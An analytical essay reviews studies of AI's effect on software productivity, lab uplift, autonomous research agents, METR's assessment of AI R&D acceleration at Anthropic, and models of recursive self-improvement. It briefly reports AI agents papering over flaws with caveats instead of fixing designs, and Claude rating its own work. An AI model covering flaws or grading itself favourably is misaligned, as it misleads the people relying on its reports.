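*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set them the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

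AI probably caused only part of this rise. The main estimate compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removes changes that affected the whole company in the same month. It implies that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI. Their average estimates are 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

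The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This difference fits reasonably well with the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in old, mature projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

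More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software production, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and its last column adds agents that work unsupervised on a remote computer.

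| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases of finished software | +10% | +20% | +30% |

People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate these figures. To check the size of this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from a paid GitHub subscription, and a 23% increase from Docker, a program for packaging software. So some of the measured effect of AI tools may be due to when people adopt them, but probably not most of it.

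They then checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers published more new apps from mid-2025, although the increase varied a lot between marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months, which they estimated from ratings and downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between AI use and output. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

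### Laboratory work and research projects

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in hands-on biology, which ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves procedures that model how a virologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core procedures, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

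Only nine people in the whole trial completed them, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the procedures estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A higher share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The models explained routine procedures well but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

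Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI without a human partner. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments on each question. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a major conference.

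The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help only with logistics, such as a bug in the software that ran them. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from sensible hypotheses, but tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets and dropped them within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Each agent stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

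Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators what would happen. Nearly all expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which was too pessimistic. Their median estimate of the chance that the agents would write a paper good enough for at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own preferred approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. It is unclear how much AI research at the leading companies is open-ended in this way, and how much consists of improving a number that a computer can check.

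### Why a faster task need not mean a faster job

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a task fills 40% of the time in a process, and AI does it ten times faster. The task now takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%. The process therefore takes 64% as long as before, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a process by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

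1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If *f* is 40%, the factor cannot exceed 1.67, even if the task takes no time. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI has to speed up steps that take up at least 90% of its time. A system could therefore be superhuman at writing code and still leave a software company less than twice as productive.

Other steps may also get slower. If checking the work took 10% of the original time and the extra output doubles that, the process in the example takes 74% as long as before, and the gain shrinks to 1.35 times. Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed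 by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research projects on GitHub, humans review pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor's weight is taken into account, so a few very active accounts may be responsible.

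Demirer and colleagues estimate how tightly the stages of software production depend on each other. In their model, the output *Y* of each stage combines what the previous stage supplies, *X*, with human effort at that stage, *H*. If all three equal 1 before AI arrives, their estimates from autocomplete correspond to

*Y* = (0.75 *X*^−3 + 0.25 *H*^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input barely makes up for a lack of the other. If *X* grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, *Y* never exceeds 1.59. Five such stages lie between lines of code and releases, so even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. The model is very stylised, but it helps to interpret the table. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which is more than extra code alone could achieve in this model. They must also be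 helping with later stages, where one would expect further gains.

The developers in METR's first trial reported that AI did not use the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years of work on their projects. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested feature but left out tests and documentation that the maintainers require. Automatic scoring easily misses such omissions. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

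The goal in research is also often unclear. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide what would count as an answer, when to give up on an idea and whether the paper was good enough. Benchmarks with a fixed score don't test these judgments, because whoever wrote the scoring rule has already made them.

Unreliable help can even cost time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing an AI and checking its work takes half an hour. If the result is usable 44% of the time and the person otherwise starts again, the average is 30 + 0.56 × 60, or about 64 minutes. The person would be better off without AI, although the AI can do nearly half of the tasks. Once the success rate passes 50%, AI starts to save time, and at 90% the average falls to 36 minutes. Steady progress on a benchmark can therefore go unnoticed at work for a while and then matter quite suddenly. (In METR's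 first trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, though a suggestion is usually much smaller than a task.)

### How much older models explain

One objection to these studies is that they describe AI systems people no longer use. At the recent pace of growth in time horizons, a study published a year after data collection describes models with about a tenth of the current horizon. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many developers used in METR's first trial.

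This reply removes most of the 19% slowdown's value as evidence about current AI. METR itself thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. The reply also weakens the result of Hong and colleagues, since newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences and reagents, though someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

The reply is weaker against the finding that gains shrink on the way to finished software. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern with both autocomplete from 2022 and agents from 2025, even though the agents raised output more at every stage. The data in He and colleagues run to April 2026 and cover Claude Opus 4.6. Better models might well increase the pressure on reviewers, unless people come to trust AI to do the reviewing too. Kirgis and colleagues used models from mid-2026, so the lag there is only a few months. Their agents' poor judgement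 might still disappear within one or two model generations, and a sample of two papers doesn't show how hard it will be to fix.

How much the lag matters also depends on why the gains have been growing. Demirer and colleagues credit better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits was stable until Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then rose sharply. Early users of autocomplete, whose tool kept the same model, showed no such rise. A study by He and colleagues finds that developers' output grows as they gain experience with AI, but it can't separate the effect of experience from that of new models. When the researchers ran their test on August 2025, a month without a model release, they found an "effect" as large as for the real releases. If better models are the main cause, published studies understate what people can do with AI today. If practice matters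 more, a new model will take months to show its full effect.

### Adoption by firms

Adoption figures measure diffusion, meaning how widely people use a technology, which is different from what the technology can do. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A firm where one person drafts letters with AI may count the same as one that has automated half its work. (Adoption in factories comes up in the section on production costs.)

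Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that report any effect of AI on their operating profit has stayed at 37%. Low adoption is compatible with very capable AI. The developers studied by He and colleagues had an explicit target and no limit on their AI use, and they still needed ten months to double their output of pull requests.

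## Measurements of AI research inside the companies

If AI raises anyone's output quickly, it should do so at the companies that build it, because their researchers can use new models months before release and much of their work consists of code and experiments that a computer can score. Their gains also affect forecast dates more than gains at other software firms do, because faster AI research can steepen the capability trend itself. AI research acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up overall AI progress. It is usually smaller than an individual researcher's gain in output, because experiments, computing power and decisions can hold up the rest of the process.

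Most of what outsiders know about AI research inside the companies comes from the companies themselves. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November and uses data that Anthropic had never before shown to an outside evaluator.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's employees took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. They interviewed about 15 staff members and examined records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents.

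METR also saw test scores for three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With these scores, METR could see a change of pace earlier than people who follow only public releases could.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions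 match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The METR team had access to the hidden evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the team still disagreed about what it showed overall.

### A steeper line since October 2025

The main measurement that Anthropic let METR publish uses the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic computes with internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more for those benchmarks than for outside tests, so an AECI score doesn't translate directly into a score on Epoch's index.

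Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores rose about as much in one year as in the previous two. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from this and the hidden evidence that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

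The 95% interval covers the statistical noise in one way of analysing the scores. Other choices of data and method give other answers:

| Estimate | Data or method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | Anthropic's models, including the newest internal ones | 1.9 times |
| METR, alternative analyses | Other reasonable choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, all developers | Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
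| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's models, without the newest internal ones | 1.7 times |
| Toby Ord | A one-off jump for the Mythos models | 1.4 times |

The system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. A few recent models therefore strongly affect the result. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

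The philosopher Toby Ord is less convinced, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in one year. If 5 of the 19 came from a single large run, the underlying pace rose from 10 to 14 points a year, a factor of 1.4. The next year would bring 14 points, unless the company made another large increase in the size of its training run. The podcaster Rodriguez, who made an episode about METR's report for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls Ord's objection the strongest she has seen.

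METR checked training compute and is confident that faster growth in it didn't cause the acceleration. This answers part of Ord's objection, but compute can grow steadily over several years while the amount used to train each model rises in jumps, if a company trains a few models at one size and then moves to a much larger one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers Ord differently. He says the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. According to Rodriguez, METR says the removed evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That should count for something, because METR had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would make a marked acceleration surprising. But nobody outside can check how the removed evidence bears on Ord's alternative.

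The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its recent progress was catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Under the first explanation, if Anthropic's scores rose 20% more slowly in the baseline period than its research would normally have raised them, the speed-up is about 1.5 times instead of 1.9. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the comparison with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli came away convinced.

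The index also covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on less well-defined work may not have sped up as much, and METR gives this as one reason it might be overestimating the change. It also gives reasons it might be underestimating the change, one of which is that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. Mathematics may be an example, where progress on tests has not sped up much but AI systems have begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

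### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It calls this figure very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

The guess implies that AI has sped Anthropic up by less than a factor of two. If the old pace was 1, the current pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without that contribution. AI research acceleration is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7 times. With METR's low and high values for the current pace, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1 times. These figures leave out any help AI already gave in the baseline period, and it probably gave some. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents thought in retrospect that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025.

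The remaining evidence is mostly circumstantial. The speed-up began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez reports that these can't explain why it has lasted. However, METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the evidence from timing. The argument that AI is the main cause depends more on what happened later, as AI's contribution grew.

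Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists them and does not yet make significant fully autonomous contributions. One said that people give Claude ten ideas at a time to see which work, and that promising directions had come entirely from this. There are early signs of autonomous contributions in several parts of the training process.

#### Staff who say they work twelve times as fast

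In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

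Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests an exact meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up for technical employees who worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. By this definition, a 12-fold gain would be equivalent to each employee doing a day and a half of work every hour.

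Still, a 12-fold gain on some tasks would fit a doubled pace quite well. By the formula in the previous section, a company that did 55% of its research process 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old speed, would finish the whole process twice as fast. The polls can't confirm that this happened, because nobody knows what share of the work the employees had in mind or how much they exaggerated.

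Code output is a firmer measure but is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, examines what the increase means for research. If a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and code is no more verbose, every standard economic model he tries implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output.

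This is plausible under one such model, the Cobb-Douglas model, in which output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of working time. If researchers spend a third of their time on code, eight times as much code doubles their output (8^(1/3) = 2). If they spend half their time on it, their output is 2.8 times as high.

Other people at METR disagree with the conclusion, and Kwa says only Claude, not a second human, has checked the mathematics. The assumption about quality is the main weakness. AI tends to write a lot of code, and the study by Demirer and colleagues found that most of the extra code does not end up in finished software. Even if researchers doubled their output, the pace of progress would rise by less, because they would still share the same computers for experiments.

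### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from start to finish under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was rating its own work, and a newer model might rate the same work differently.

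Even if the 26% figure is accurate, Claude leading that share of the work would not be enough to double the pace. If Claude did its share in no time and people did the rest as before, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The remaining gain would have to come from the other 74%, where people lead and Claude assists. This agrees with what researchers told METR. The calculation would change if Claude mostly led projects that nobody would otherwise have started, because extra projects don't shorten the existing ones.

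Other internal results have risen quickly. Tom's Hardware lists several from June, all self-reported and unaudited. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The improvement is large, but the test covers only one step of AI research.

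#### The factor of two in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safety measures the company will take as its models improve, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

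In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate 1.97 for one of the main indicators.

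No measurement described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the data did not support the contrast in the public wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also says that the public report understates the acceleration overall, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. METR (2026) had already found in May that the argument in the previous risk report did not support its conclusion. That report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it.

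Anthropic's position has changed since August. In September, the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also thinks METR's findings show that the threshold has been crossed.

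The policy compares the current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compares it with a period that may have been unusually slow. A 1.9-fold speed-up over a slow period could therefore be well below twofold under the policy's rule. The company's incentives could bias its own figures in either direction. A firm about to sell shares may want to show rapid progress, but a firm that has promised stronger security at a twofold speed-up may prefer to report slightly less.

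### OpenAI's research intern and a sceptical reading

OpenAI has published less about the overall pace of its research and more about what its systems can do. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

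OpenAI's agents need a good deal of supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed. An agent that finishes a task with help has saved someone time, but its success doesn't show that it could have finished alone. No outside group has spent weeks with OpenAI's research data as METR did at Anthropic, so OpenAI's announcement deserves somewhat less weight.

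Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's data differently. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that results on the company's real research tasks have been flat while scores on public benchmarks have climbed. If he is right, benchmarks exaggerate progress on the work that would let AI improve itself. His evidence concerns the kind of work that the AECI leaves out, and is the best reason to doubt that METR's doubling extends to research as a whole.

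It doesn't refute METR's finding, however. Naam was writing in September about another company, before anyone outside Anthropic had seen scores for its newest models. Research can also speed up while the rate of autonomous success stays flat. For example, an agent might still finish only one in five real research tasks alone, as it did last year, but now take a tenth of the time to code and run the experiments that a researcher designs. Most of the help that Anthropic's researchers described to METR was of this kind.

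The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering for two papers but chose weak experiments, which fits both accounts. A company with enough staff can supply the judgement that such agents lack. It is unclear how far beyond a doubling a company could go with AI that still needs this help.

### A faster pace and an unknown distance

METR's report is strong evidence that progress at Anthropic is fast. Even its lowest alternative estimate is a speed-up of 1.1 times over a period when AI systems were already improving quickly. Some people who had expected little change have said they were wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to thezvi.

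METR's study is weaker evidence about the whole industry because it covered only Anthropic. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, the best available models may not be improving twice as fast. METR also did not measure whether acceleration at Anthropic leads to acceleration elsewhere.

METR also considered whether limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, or data might stop progress in the next 12 months, and found no significant bottleneck. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. thezvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. The finding doesn't show whether a year of continued progress would be enough for AGI.

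A forecaster can't turn a pace into a date without also knowing how much progress is left. METR does not estimate this, and nobody has shown which AECI score would correspond to AGI. Suppose AGI is 4, 10 or 40 years away at Anthropic's old pace. If the pace has doubled and stays at that level, AGI is 2, 5 or 20 years away. The last column instead assumes that the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second, eight times in the third, and so on.

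| Wait at the old pace | Wait at a steady double pace | Wait if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 40 years | 20 years | 4.3 years |

If progress continues at a steady double pace, someone who doesn't know how far away AGI is can't say whether it will take 2 years or 20. If the pace keeps doubling, a tenfold uncertainty about that distance shifts the date by less than three years. This is why people who agree on METR's measurements can disagree so much about dates. METR found some signs that growth has sped up further in recent months, but its data can't distinguish 1.5 times from 2.8 times over a whole year, so they can't show whether the pace itself is doubling.

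## Models that turn compute and research effort into dates

Some models estimate when AGI will arrive by working out how much training compute it would take and when the largest training runs will reach that amount. Newer ones also estimate how the pace of progress changes once AI does part of the research.

### Biological anchors and the Direct Approach

The best-known compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many AGI would take, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One guess was that AGI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She then estimated the growth of *effective compute*, which is the compute companies can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. Her central date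 for AGI was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this date is no longer plausible, even though Cotra predicted spending and chip prices quite well. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at 200% a year, which means efficiency triples annually.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can move the forecast date by years. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, and actual compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. AGI would then arrive 18 years after GPT-3 if algorithmic efficiency improves by 30% a year, but in under 12 years if it triples annually.

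Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, which they could not do for AGI. This was sensible, but later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where people have already made the obvious improvements. The image test was an easy task. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

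In 2023 the forecaster Tom Davidson published a revised version in which AI speeds up AI research, and the central date moved from 2053 to 2043. He had also assumed that algorithms would improve slowly.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, replaced the guesses about brains with measurements of language models. These models learn by predicting text, and their errors shrink predictably as training compute grows. The Direct Approach extends this trend to the point where a judge could hardly tell the model's writing from an expert's, even over the length of a scientific paper, and treats the compute at that point as a rough upper limit on what AGI would require. It still assumes that an AI that can write such a paper can also do the work the paper describes.

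Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now put AGI in the 2030s, but that no one has independently validated the influential ones. They recommend stress-testing these models the way climate models are stress-tested.

### When AI does the research

The newer models borrow an equation that economists use for research in general. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute, and let *R* be research effort. Then

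(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out.

As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can add staff and equipment. If AI does the research, *R* rises with *A*, because better software makes the AI a better researcher. In the simplest case *R* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *c* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Growth then speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller.

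If *β* is 1 and *λ* is 1.2, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If *β* is still 1 but *λ* is 0.8, the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long.

| *λ* (with *β* = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2 years 11 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years |
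| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10 years 1 month |

If *λ* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. No real process does that, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but we can't work out when from the equation itself.

In the bottom row of the table, a company has automated all its research, but its progress still slows down. Economists have found that steady progress in farming and semiconductors takes more and more research effort. I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

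### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same kind of equation to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Most of them are academic economists, and the lead author works at METR. Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

- the return to research, which is *λ*/*β* in the notation above and which they estimate at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
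- the gain in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or about 7 points for a tripling;
- the gain in research effort from each extra point on the index.

The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1. With a return of 1, progress slows unless each tripling of efficiency also triples research effort. Each tripling adds about 7 index points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

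Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity, so they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which studies had found no clear benefit, scored 16 points less than Claude Opus 4.8, the model they use for comparison. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the survey almost certainly exaggerates the gain. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

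The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. One cited estimate puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when later stages of training are included. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the 9% estimate lies above it. But if productivity only doubled, each point added only about 4%. The data are too poor to show whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

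Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates came out in September, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Taken at face value, the doubling of self-reported productivity in Anthropic's Slack polls would meet the 15% threshold if the newest internal model scored no more than about five points higher than Mythos 5. However, those polls are weak evidence.

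A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. With a gain of 9% per point, a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%. That is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but it amplifies the growth from new staff and chips. If the loop stayed at this strength, efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without AI's help, and then stay at that rate. METR's finding is therefore consistent with progress either settling at a fast, steady rate or continuing to accelerate.

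#### Revenue as a second loop

Better AI also brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and other economists published a general model in 2026 that includes this loop. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and add up the strengths of three loops: the software loop, revenue spent on training compute and data, and revenue spent on experiments and on running AI researchers. No single loop has to be above 1 as long as the total is. The calculation requires five further quantities, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the full estimate for later work. They expect the two revenue loops to be slower than the software loop, because companies have to sell products and build data centres.

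### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI researchers, whether people or programs, need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and similar work, and 10% into final training runs.

The equation can include experiment compute as a second input. Let *R* = *N*^*a* · *E*^(1−*a*), where *N* is the amount of AI research labour and *E* is the compute for experiments. If *N* rises with *A* while *E* stays fixed, growth speeds up only if *aλ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* = 1.2 and *β* = 1, *a* must exceed 0.83. If *a* is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so the loop in the top row of the table no longer makes growth speed up.

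If companies keep adding chips, progress can settle at a steady rate instead. In this example, efficiency would grow 1.5 times as fast as experiment compute, measured in doublings per year. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grew at the same rate, efficiency would grow sixfold a year, well above its recent threefold growth.

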